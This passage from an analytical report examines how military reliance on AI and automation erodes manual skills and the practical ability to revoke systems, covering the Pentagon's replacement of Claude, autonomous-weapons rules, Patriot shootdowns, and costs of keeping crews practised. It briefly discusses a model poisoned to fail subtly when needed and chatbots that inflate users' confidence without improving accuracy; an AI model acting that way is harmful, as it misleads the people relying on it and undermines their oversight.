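The Pentagon carried out the order mainly by replacing Claude with other AI models. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reported that defence companies also began switching to other services within days of the order. During the legal fight, the Pentagon signed agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the BBC's sources said that parts of the military had expanded their use of OpenAI's tools. The spreadsheet searches are the only reported case of people taking over Claude's tasks, and they may have lasted only until another model was ready.

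The Pentagon kept using Claude in Iran even though it had the authority to stop and had formally called Claude a risk to national security. This does not prove that it kept Claude only because its people could not do the work. Its own order allowed six more months of use, and it was waiting for other models rather than for retrained analysts. Officials may also have thought the danger was not urgent. In court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose inner workings are hidden.

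The removal also took place under unusually easy conditions. The Pentagon had months of notice, several rival companies wanted the work, and Anthropic's chief executive had repeatedly offered to help with the handover. Russian troops had none of these advantages when they lost Starlink that February. If the Pentagon had discovered a dangerous fault in Claude during the first week of the war, it would have needed a fallback within hours, and no other model was ready to take over in Maven. Nobody ordered the Pentagon's analysts to try working by hand, so it is unknown whether they could have kept up.

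Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, and his solution was to buy from several companies. Having several suppliers makes it easier to drop any one of them, but offers little protection if a network failure cuts off all the models at once or if commanders decide that no language model should help choose targets.

Meanwhile, staff may be getting less practice at working without AI. One official told Vincent that members of the official's team had to run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in, a rule meant to make them learn a new skill. If other offices adopt similar rules, the Pentagon will find it harder to work without AI, even though it will be able to replace its next AI supplier more easily.

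## Does dependence leave commanders no practical option of revoking autonomous systems?

US policy requires that people be able to switch off an autonomous weapon, but it does not require a force to be able to do the weapon's job without it. A commander who suspects a fault therefore has to weigh the harm the weapon might do against the fighting power he would lose by switching it off. That loss is greater if his troops are out of practice at doing the job themselves.

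### What do the rules require?

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets US policy on weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that the Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023.

The directive requires designers to give trained operators clear procedures for turning a weapon's functions on and off. If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get more input from an operator. The directive also includes the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, one of which, "governable", calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour.

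The directive requires human judgment over the use of force, but a person doesn't have to approve each shot, because the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that attack without further operator input. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, instead read it as requiring human involvement in every engagement.

Before the Pentagon fields a new autonomous weapon, senior officials normally check its deactivation procedures and check that engineers can reprogramme it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Designers would still have to provide a way to turn the weapon off, but no senior official would have to confirm that they had done so.

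The directive requires the armed services to certify that operators have been trained on the weapon and the tactics for using it, but it does not require a unit to show that it can do the task with the weapon off. A crew could meet the requirements by knowing how to shut the weapon down, even if they did not know how to fight without it.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, including much of the planning and intelligence software that staff may come to depend on. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the Pentagon would need a new definition to treat the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

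These rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which drew on The Washington Post, reported that the new version was still not public at the end of September. Earlier that month, at United Nations talks in Geneva, American and Russian diplomats had pushed through the removal of several safeguards from draft international rules. One would have required a person to verify AI-identified targets before an attack. The 2023 directive has some provisions similar to the removed safeguards, so the revision may loosen them too.

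Congress might tighten the rules instead. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require that autonomous weapons can be stopped and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### When is it worth switching a system off?

A simple rule is to revoke a system when the expected harm from keeping it exceeds the fighting power the force would lose without it. Expected harm is the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a force has a fighting power of 100 with the system, 80 without it if its crews are practised, and 30 if they are not.

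| | Practised crews | Unpractised crews |
|---|---|---|
| Power with the system | 100 | 100 |
| Power without it | 80 | 30 |
| Expected harm needed to justify revocation | More than 20 | More than 70 |

If the expected harm is 50, keeping the system leaves either force with an effective power of 50. The practised force should switch it off because it can reach 80 by hand, but the unpractised force should keep it because it would fall to 30 without it. If the expected harm is 80, both should switch it off, since even the unpractised force's 30 is better than the 20 it would have if it kept the system.

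Atrophy therefore increases what a force loses by revoking an autonomous system, but commanders can still revoke it. A weapon that keeps firing on its own side can do more than 100 units of harm, so even a force that could do nothing without it should switch it off.

Pentagon policy accepts such a trade-off. The Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while meeting the mission's objectives, and specifically rules out the safest course, which is never to engage a target. But commanders cannot weigh every harm against fighting power, because the law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks on civilians, however much of that power a force would lose by stopping them.

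Lack of practice also makes it harder to act on a suspected fault. If a real fault would eliminate all 100 units of either force's power, the practised force should switch the system off once the chance of a fault passes 20 per cent, but the unpractised force should wait until it passes 70 per cent.

Suppose both commanders initially put the chance of a fault at 10 per cent, and a strange incident is three times as likely if the fault is real. Their estimate rises to 25 per cent after one incident, 50 per cent after two and 75 per cent after three. The practised force stops using the system after the first incident, while the unpractised force has to wait for two more.

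### How much does time help?

A force that is out of practice can relearn the task after it switches the autonomous system off. Suppose the force's power rises steadily from 30 to 80 over 40 days and then stays there. The average loss from revocation then depends on how far ahead the commander looks.

| Period considered | Average power without the system | Average loss of power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 36 | 64 |
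| 40 days | 55 | 45 |
| 100 days | 70 | 30 |
| 1,000 days | 79 | 21 |

In peacetime a commander can judge the effects of revoking a system over a longer period, and over 1,000 days an unpractised force loses almost as little from revocation as a practised one. The commander can also keep the system in reserve while crews retrain. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude. Skills take longer to recover if most of the people who once had them have left.

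The average can be misleading in war. If the enemy attacks on the third day, it faces a force with a power of about 34, which may not survive long enough to reach 80. A wartime commander may therefore have to keep a system they would have withdrawn in peacetime on the same evidence.

Revoking an autonomous system is easier in peacetime, but commanders then have less reason to consider it, because a weapon that is not firing does little visible harm and the cost of retraining is obvious. They may not learn how serious a fault is until war starts.

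### When would retraining not help?

Retraining can restore skill, but some tasks are beyond people however much they practise. Suppose 20 missiles approach a base and the defenders have 60 seconds to decide which to intercept. An unpractised operator who needs 15 seconds per decision can deal with four missiles. A practised one who needs 10 seconds can deal with six, while a computer can deal with all 20.

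The next table divides the performance lost when the system is switched off into a part that practice can recover and a part that it cannot. The first task uses the earlier example, and the second uses the share of missiles dealt with.

| | Task in the earlier example | Missile defence |
|---|---|---|
| Power with the system | 100 | 100 |
| Power with practised crews | 80 | 30 |
| Power with unpractised crews | 30 | 20 |
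| Loss that practice can recover | 50 | 10 |
| Loss that practice cannot recover | 20 | 70 |

In the missile example, the force would depend on the computer even if its operators practised every day. Adding operators might help, since four practised operators who each took ten seconds per decision could make 24 decisions in a minute, if they had enough consoles and did not all choose the same missile. But if each missile gave only five seconds' warning, operators who needed ten seconds could not stop it, however many there were.

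How fast a force needs to act depends partly on the enemy. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new guidance on how its forces choose targets. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the guidance says the speed of future warfare and advances by adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

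If rivals speed up in this way, a staff could keep all its planning skills and still become dependent on automation, because a plan that takes two hours to make may be useless against an enemy who can make one in three minutes.

### Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Its computer tracks aircraft and missiles, classifies them and recommends which to attack. An operator has to approve each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

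On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the operators approved the launch. According to British investigators, the operators had about a minute to decide. They had completed their training, but it had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

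Commanders tightened the rules on firing after the Tornado's loss, but on 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the launchers were on standby and could not fire when a false ballistic missile track appeared. Headquarters ordered them to the ready position as a precaution, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

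Standby had let the force hold its fire while keeping the system in automatic mode. This worked only as long as everyone remembered which setting was preventing a launch.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, analysed the shootdowns in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He blamed uncritical trust in the automation and training that relied heavily on routine drills. He thought a person in the control loop has little real control without the expertise to judge when the machine is wrong. The operators' training had never given them enough of this expertise, so they had not lost it through disuse.

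The Army could not have replaced Patriot with a manual method, since nobody can aim at a ballistic missile by hand. It credited Patriot with destroying nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so switching the system off would have exposed coalition troops. But Iraq's air force did not fly during the invasion, so an order to stop shooting at aircraft would have added almost no risk.

But such an order might not have saved either aircraft, because Patriot had misidentified both as missiles, and a restriction on targets depends on the system identifying them correctly.

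In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that crews had run Patriot largely automatically. This suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq had launched few missiles and the coalition had flown about 41,000 aircraft sorties. With so many friendly aircraft passing so many radars, even a very rare error was likely to occur. If Patriot made one fatal mistake per million observations of a friendly aircraft, three million observations would produce about three such mistakes.

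The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training. The Army kept Patriot, and in 2017 Hawley still considered its training inadequate. The military restricted a dangerous system during a war but could not do without it, mainly because humans could not do the task themselves.

### Can a commander switch off only part of a system?

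Commanders can often reduce a system's role without withdrawing it. Each option depends on the fault being of a certain kind.

| Option | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Require an operator to approve each attack | Attacks come too fast to judge, or the operator approves everything |
| Limit the system to certain areas | The system has the wrong position, or friendly forces enter the area |
| Limit it to certain targets | The system misidentifies targets |
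| Withdraw it from one unit at a time | The fault does serious harm before the last unit gives it up |
| Reprogramme it | Nobody has found the cause |
| Replace it with another system | The replacement has the same fault or is not ready |

These options matter most to a force that cannot do the work by hand. The next table uses the earlier example of a system whose fault causes an expected harm of 50, with an assumed power of 85 for a restricted version and 95 for a replacement.

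| Choice | Power | Expected harm | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the system | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Restrict it, and avoid most of the fault | 85 | 15 | 70 |
| Restrict it, but miss the fault | 85 | 50 | 35 |
| Replace it with a sound system | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Replace it with one that has the same fault | 95 | 50 | 45 |
| Work by hand with practised crews | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Work by hand with unpractised crews | 30 | 0 | 30 |

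The unpractised force can avoid the fault if it finds an effective restriction or a sound replacement. If no restriction addresses the fault and every replacement shares it, the force's best choice is to keep the faulty system, whereas the practised force would still have 80. Atrophy has then removed the commander's practical option of revoking the system, at least until the crews have had time to retrain.

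A replacement can have the same fault as the revoked system because it uses the same component, relies on the same satellite signal or was trained on similar data. The reason for revocation can also apply to every replacement. A government that distrusts one AI model because nobody can inspect its reasoning would have the same objection to rival models.

A fallback can have its own faults. *Silent Victory* (1975), Clay Blair's history of the US submarine war against Japan, describes a torpedo with a magnetic detonator that was supposed to set it off beneath a ship's hull but often went off early or not at all. In June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered his submarines to switch it off and rely on a simpler detonator that worked on contact. Crews then found that this detonator often failed when the torpedo hit a ship squarely.

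The Navy corrected the contact detonator within a few months. Nimitz's order shows that a commander can revoke an automatic function in the middle of a major war. But he issued it about 18 months after the war began, and until then the faulty magnetic device had helped hide the detonator's defect.

### Would anyone notice that something was wrong?

To apply the decision rule, a commander must be able to estimate the harm a system is doing. Skill atrophy could weaken that ability too, because someone who no longer does a task may not know what a good result looks like.

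Annett and Giordano argue that users become less likely to question a system as it proves fast and consistent. They add that commanders may assess the effects of an attack through the same data systems that shaped the decision to attack. If the software wrongly identifies a building as a headquarters, for example, it may later report that the attack destroyed a headquarters. Their opinion piece presents no data, but it describes a plausible way for an error to go unnoticed.

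Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine automation bias, and Perry World House warns that AI aids may encourage it by reducing people's mental work. Discussing a problem with the machine may not correct this bias. Washington Technology reported that Princeton researchers found a popular chatbot's default replies made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. The study did not concern soldiers, but the same could happen to a staff officer who asks a chatbot to check his reasoning.

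Sabotage would be even harder to notice. Emil Michael of the Pentagon said in March 2026 that a rogue developer might poison a model so that it failed to do what its users wanted when they needed it. A careful saboteur would make the errors small, so analysts would have to know the subject well to catch them.

Missed warnings delay revocation most in the force that needs the most evidence. In the earlier example, the practised commander switched off the system after one incident and the unpractised commander after three. If each force notices only half of its incidents, the practised commander will switch off the system after an average of two incidents and the unpractised commander after six.

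The philosopher Shannon Vallor extended the idea of lost skill to moral judgment in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), using the term "moral deskilling". She argued that people learn to act well by practising in real situations, much as they learn a craft. If machines take over decisions about whether force is justified, soldiers may fail to develop that judgment or may lose it.

An officer affected by moral deskilling might see that a system was hitting its assigned targets but fail to notice that some were wrong to attack. Vallor's argument is philosophical, and she did not measure soldiers' judgment. In a later paper she accepted that technology could also help people develop moral skills, depending on how they used it. A simulator that made officers justify hundreds of difficult decisions might give them more practice than a real war would.

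Probasco's *Foreign Affairs* essay on AI and military judgment also covers the Pentagon's use of AI in training, according to CSET. Officers who learn to plan with AI from the start would have no earlier experience to compare its advice with.

However, noticing harm does not always take expertise. Nobody needed to understand Patriot's software to know that it had shot down a Tornado. Pilots, allied forces and local people can all report what a weapon has done. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such a record could reveal a pattern that no single unit would see.

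Outside reports are less useful for software that gives advice. A planning tool that makes every plan slightly worse causes no crash for anyone to report, and officers can blame poor results on the weather or the enemy. A force may need people who still plan without the tool, so that it can compare their plans with the tool's.

### Could a whole society lose the ability to go back?

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside apply the argument to societies as well as armies in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They describe a gradual slide into dependence, in which competition leads organisations to hand more work to AI. Life becomes faster and more complex, so people need AI to manage it and hand over still more. People have little reason to learn skills they do not use, and eventually they no longer understand how their society works well enough to run it, a condition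 the researchers call enfeeblement.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines can fill those roles, people lose influence even if they remain as capable as before. A ruler who replaces human troops with obedient machines no longer has to consider whether the troops would obey an order to fire on a crowd. Retraining former soldiers would not restore this check unless the ruler needed them again.

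In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that people could lose their autonomy even to an AI that acted in their best interests. Once its decisions were consistently better than theirs, they could either submit to it or decide for themselves and get worse results. Under the decision rule, they would never revoke such a system, because keeping it would do little harm and giving it up would do a lot.

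Krook avoids this conclusion by treating the loss of autonomy as a harm that no benefit can make up for. This argument is somewhat persuasive for decisions about how to live, but less so for a weapon, which a commander keeps mainly because it helps him carry out a mission.

Militaries have some protection against enfeeblement that civilian societies lack. Hendrycks and his colleagues expect people to stop learning skills they do not need every day, but militaries pay people to practise for events that may never happen. The US Navy, for example, has sailors practise navigating with a sextant.

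Unlike most civilian companies, armies also have to prepare for enemy attacks on the systems they rely on. But this does not necessarily lead them back to manual work. In Ukraine, both sides responded to jamming mostly with new or modified machines.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and more and more people to work at controlling it through means such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. On this view, people would replace some old skills with new ones and stay in charge. But their analysis leaves out military AI, and a force that fears a faster rival may feel unable to adopt AI slowly.

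## How can a force keep a manual option, and what does it cost?

A force has a manual option for a task if enough of its people are in practice and have the right equipment to do it without the automated system. No force has the resources to maintain this for every task it automates, so it first has to choose which skills to keep.

### Which skills should soldiers keep?

In the Modern War Institute article *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, Reid (2026) proposed that the US Army draw a "competence line". Leaders would sort tasks into those that machines should take over, those that people should do with machines, and those that soldiers must still be able to do unaided. Commanders would then train and assess their soldiers accordingly. The shared tasks may be the hardest to handle. Reid wants human judgment to guard against flawed AI output, but an officer who has never made a plan may be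 a poor judge of one.

Army Cyber Command already does some of this sorting. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) describes a board that decides which tasks AI agents may do without supervision. In October, people were still supervising all of the agents' work. The board could also decide which tasks the command's analysts should keep practising.

Four questions would help with the sorting:

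- Can a person do the task well enough, in the time available, without the system?
- How likely is the force to lose the system, through attack, failure or its own decision to revoke it?
- How much harm would follow if nobody could do the task?
- Could people relearn the task before that harm occurred?

If people cannot do the task, practice is pointless and the force needs another machine. If they could relearn it in time, most can stop practising as long as someone remains to teach them. The table applies these questions to five tasks. The answers are rough judgments, and a real force would need its own figures.

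| Task | Can people do it unaided? | Risk of losing the system in war | Time to relearn and time available | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the way on foot | Yes | High | Days to relearn, but perhaps only minutes available | Everyone practises |
| Plotting artillery fire | Yes, more slowly | High | Perhaps weeks to relearn, but only minutes available | Fire direction crews practise |
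| Navigating in mid-ocean | Yes, in clear weather | Moderate | Months to prepare a crew, but hours available | A few people on each ship practise |
| Intercepting many missiles at once | Only a few of them | Moderate | Practice adds little | Buy a backup machine |
| Drafting routine reports | Yes | Moderate | Days to relearn, and delay does little harm | Let practice lapse |

### How do airlines keep pilots in practice?

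Civil aviation has the most developed guidance on regular practice without automation. In 2013 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, called for more manual flying and suggested that pilots practise it when their workload was low.

The FAA's more detailed advice in *Flightpath Management* (2022) is that every pilot should be "fully capable" of flying the aircraft by hand, and that each airline should identify suitable opportunities to do so on its normal flights. *AC 120-123*, a post by bLizZuE on a pilots' forum, quotes advice that pilots should at least sometimes fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and potentially an entire flight. Airlines should also let them practise with different combinations of aids switched off.

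The skills a pilot practises depend on which systems he turns off. A flight director is a display that shows the pilot how to steer. If he turns off the autopilot but leaves the flight director on, he practises handling the aircraft while a computer still works out where to point it. If he turns off both, he has to work that out himself. Similarly, gunners who fire by hand but let a computer calculate the aim will not keep the skill of calculating it.

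The European regulator is more cautious about practising with passengers aboard. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) supports manual flying but advises airlines to assess carefully when pilots should do it, taking into account weather, traffic and the crew's experience. It also advises airlines to use recorded flight data to check whether hand flying makes flights less precise. Both regulators' guidance is voluntary.

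Nobody appears to have measured whether this guidance has made pilots better at flying by hand. According to Gan and Gan, the inspector general's 2016 audit also found that the FAA had no process to ensure pilots stayed proficient. EASA reports that some European airlines require full automation except for takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height. Researchers could test pilots from both groups in a simulator to see whether such encouragement improves manual flying, though they would have to allow for differences in routes and training.

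Some professions make regular practice compulsory. An American airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. A reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. A similar military rule could require each fire direction crew to complete a fixed number of missions by hand every quarter. Inspectors could check this easily, but the check would show only that the crew had practised, not that it was competent.

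### How much practice is enough?

*The enrichment paradox* simulates the effect of making people do a fixed share of their tasks without AI. In the simulation, the AI has 90 per cent of a fully skilled person's capability and is unavailable 5 per cent of the time.

| Share of tasks people must do without AI | Average human capability at the end (full skill = 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
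| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

In a model, a rule requiring 20 per cent unaided practice leaves people with 92 per cent more capability than they would have without it. But their capability still falls from about 0.8 to less than a third of full skill, which contradicts the researchers' claim that the rule preserves most human capability. Only the 40 per cent rule lifts the average above 0.5, the level the researchers treat as resilient.

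The researchers estimate that people who worked without AI one day a week would be about 20 per cent less productive that day, and so lose 4 per cent of the week's output. The loss could be far larger in some military work. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, head of Army Cyber Command, told a conference that an AI agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months, Ceder reported. If six months contains about 125 working days, the officer does less than 2 per cent as much per day as the agent. A unit that gave up such an agent one day a week would lose almost a fifth of its output. Eubank described one kind of work, but his example shows that no single percentage fits every task.

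### Tests that people can fail

Practice hours do not guarantee competence, so a force also has to test people with the automation switched off. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that airlines once evaluated pilots on their manual flying, but that assessments now depend heavily on how well pilots manage automated systems and keep track of the situation.

Gan and Gan propose a test for people who check work alongside an automated checker. The organisation specifies the kind of error people must catch, plants known examples among correct cases, and takes the checker away. It then counts both the errors people catch and the false alarms they raise. A military examiner could plant wrong coordinates in a list of targets. The examiner would have to count false alarms because an officer who rejected every target would catch every error.

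The test combines the two counts into a sensitivity score, *d′*:

*d′* = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct cases wrongly rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A team that catches half the errors and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct cases scores 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. To catch 90 per cent with the same false-alarm rate, it would need a score of about 2.93.

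The team would need about 3.4 times as much expertise to raise its detection rate from 50 to 90 per cent, because in Gan and Gan's model the amount of evidence people can draw on grows with the square of the score. The squared scores are about 2.71 and 8.56. People without special training would already contribute 0.25 to each, which leaves 2.46 and 8.31 for expertise to supply.

A test with 100 errors and 100 correct cases could distinguish these two teams, but it would be too imprecise to detect the skill lost over a single period in the example. To detect that loss, an organisation would have to use more cases, test more people or wait longer between tests.

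Gan and Gan also suggest borrowing three elements from the rules for reactor operators: a minimum amount of unaided work, a regular unaided test, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. The minimum would depend on how many errors people need to catch, not on a fixed number of hours. In a numerical example from their model, people must always be able to catch at least half the errors without the checker. With the two weaker checkers, this requirement adds nothing to the total cost of errors and upkeep, because the organisation already keeps enough skill to meet it. With the best checker, it adds about 15 per cent.

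One proposal for finding out whether the checker causes skills to decline is to give it to teams in random order and repeatedly test everyone's performance without it. An army could do this fairly easily when it introduces new software one unit at a time.

In March 2026, Washington Technology found little evidence that the Pentagon was taking steps to keep its AI users sharp or to track how AI affected them. The same article describes research from the Wharton business school in which people relied on AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. A good test should therefore include some cases in which the AI is on and gives a bad answer.

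Tests also need to measure individuals, since a team can pass a navigation course when only one member can navigate. Outside examiners would help, because a commander whose career suffers when his unit fails has a reason to make the test easy.

### Exercises that take the system away

Degraded-mode training can show who in a unit notices a failure, who has the authority to change methods, and whether one slow task holds up all the others.

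The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* calls for training leaders in what to do when AI fails. It compares AI with the M16 rifle, which jammed in firefights after soldiers received it with little training and no cleaning kits.

Regulations restrict jamming at American bases, so units may get little practice with it at home. A commander can order crews to turn off their receivers instead. This prepares them for a blank screen but not for false information, so some exercises should leave the system running and have it show wrong positions or a flawed plan.

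The evidence for degraded-mode training comes mainly from the problems it exposes, such as the struggles of the artillery units that Blackman had to help. It includes no comparison of units that trained this way with similar units that did not, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

A full rehearsal of withdrawing a system would test the commander's own decision to revoke it. The commander would order everyone to stop using the system, and the headquarters would work without it for several weeks, long enough to use up any plans and data the system had already produced. Staff would record how long the last user took to stop, which other software failed, and what work they had to drop. The system could stay on standby in case of a real emergency.

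No force appears to have published the results of such a rehearsal. The Pentagon learned how hard Claude was to remove only while removing it. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* (2026) proposes that the Pentagon pick one headquarters to test smaller staffs supported by AI. That headquarters would be a good place for a rehearsal, because a smaller staff might have too few people to do the work by hand.

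### Backup controls and specialists

People can use a manual skill only if their equipment allows it. A plotting chart needs little more than storage space, but designers have to build manual controls into a ship or aircraft, and adding them later can be expensive. Crews also have to practise with the backup, as the collision of USS John S. McCain showed.

A small group of specialists can preserve a skill for much less than it would cost to train everyone. The best evidence is historical. F-8 pilots who had kept up their dogfighting skills helped start Topgun, and civilian instructors helped the Navy restore celestial navigation.

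Such a group can be too small. If a unit has one specialist who is available 80 per cent of the time, it lacks the skill 20 per cent of the time. A second specialist reduces that to 4 per cent and a third to 0.8 per cent, if their absences are unrelated. A missile that hits the headquarters could kill all three, so they should work in different places. They also need regular work in their specialty and a route to promotion.

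### What would it cost?

Suppose a force has 3,000 people who plot artillery targets, and a fifth of them leave each year. A computer normally does the work, and the force loses it once, at the end of ten years. Assume that:

- Each practising plotter spends 20 hours a year working by hand, which is enough to stay competent.
- A newcomer who joins the practising group needs an extra 40 hours of training.
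- Anyone without the skill needs an 80-hour course after the computer is lost.
- The school can teach 300 people at a time, and each course takes two weeks.

If everyone practises, the force spends 60,000 hours a year on practice and 24,000 on training its 600 newcomers. This adds up to 84,000 hours, or 1.4 per cent of the plotters' working time if each works 2,000 hours a year. If nobody practises, the force spends no hours on training for ten years and then 240,000 hours retraining everyone, which takes the school 20 weeks.

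The force could also have only one plotter in ten keep practicing, which would take a total of 8,400 hours a year. If each of these 300 specialists can teach nine colleagues at once, all the plotters would have the skill again after two weeks.

| Who practises | Hours over ten years, including retraining | Share ready on the first day | Time until everyone is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 840,000 | 100% | None |
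| One in ten | 300,000 | 10% | 2 weeks |
| Nobody | 240,000 | 0% | 20 weeks |

Letting the skill lapse takes the fewest training hours. Constant practice would take fewer hours than repeated retraining only if the force lost its computers more often than about once every three years (240,000 ÷ 84,000). The argument for practice therefore depends on how much harm the force would suffer while it relearned.

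The specialists are worth the hours in this example, because they cut the delay from 20 weeks to two for 60,000 more hours than letting the skill lapse. Keeping everyone else in practice takes another 540,000 hours, equivalent to 27 full-time people a year, and removes the last two weeks. That extra practice may be worthwhile for artillery crews who could come under attack on the first day, but probably not for a headquarters that can wait two weeks.

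The example leaves out instructors' time and equipment, and it probably understates what a force that stops practising altogether would need to relearn the skill. After ten years, that force might have to find instructors and write a new course before it could begin retraining. The US Army took about two years to bring land navigation back to its sergeants' course. Twenty hours of practice a year is also an assumption, and some skills fade quickly enough to need much more.

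### When is it right to let a skill go?

Former US Air Force secretary Frank Kendall argued bluntly for machines in July 2026, saying "Let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026). People who share this view have several good reasons to let some manual skills lapse.

Soldiers now have to learn to use both maps and drones, and time spent training on one leaves less for the other. This is a good reason to stop practising skills that people could relearn before they needed them. It is a weaker reason for infantry to stop practising with maps, because they may lose GPS without warning. A force that is short of time can also train specialists instead of everyone.

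Some skills are obsolete, and unaided carrier landing may be one of them for the Navy's jet pilots. A force can reasonably drop a skill when the manual method would fail along with the machine, or when the mission no longer needs the task. Poor peacetime results alone don't make a manual method obsolete, because it only has to be better than doing nothing when the machine fails.

People can use the time AI saves them to learn another skill. *The enrichment paradox* tested this by adding a second skill to its model. When AI took over only one skill and people spent all the time it saved on the other, their average capability across both rose slightly above its starting level. When AI could do both, both skills collapsed. If the same holds for soldiers, retraining plotters as drone pilots makes sense only as long as drones still need pilots.

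Practising with a worse method can also lead to deaths. Suppose a force flies 1,000 combat missions and loses 1 per cent of its aircraft with automation but 2 per cent without it. If it flies 100 of those missions by hand for practice, it should expect to lose 11 aircraft instead of 10. The extra loss is justified only if the practice saves more than one aircraft when the automation fails.

This argument is strong against practising in combat or with passengers aboard in bad conditions, but much weaker against practising in a simulator. Gan and Gan cite medical research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught certain skills better than traditional clinical training. They caution that a force would have to check, task by task, whether an exercise covers the range of cases people meet in real work.

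A staff that insisted on planning by hand in a war might also lose people unnecessarily, because its plans could be slower and worse. According to War on the Rocks, in a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, AI produced military plans in less than a minute, and 97 per cent of them were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable.

But the company that supplied the AI had cleaned up the data and translated the text for it, so the comparison does not show how well the AI would perform on an unprepared problem. One operator called its output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. The trial supports using AI for first drafts, but it is also a reason to keep planners in practice.

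Improved backup technology may work better than any human fallback. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it has a good second checker or can safely delay its decisions. For missile defence, where people are too slow, a second machine may be the only useful backup.

A backup machine gives a force less protection if it fails for the same reasons as the main one. If each machine fails 10 per cent of the time and the failures are unrelated, both fail together 1 per cent of the time. If half of each machine's failures come from a shared cause, such as losing the same satellite signal, both fail together at least 5 per cent of the time. A person can navigate with a map or chart without that signal.
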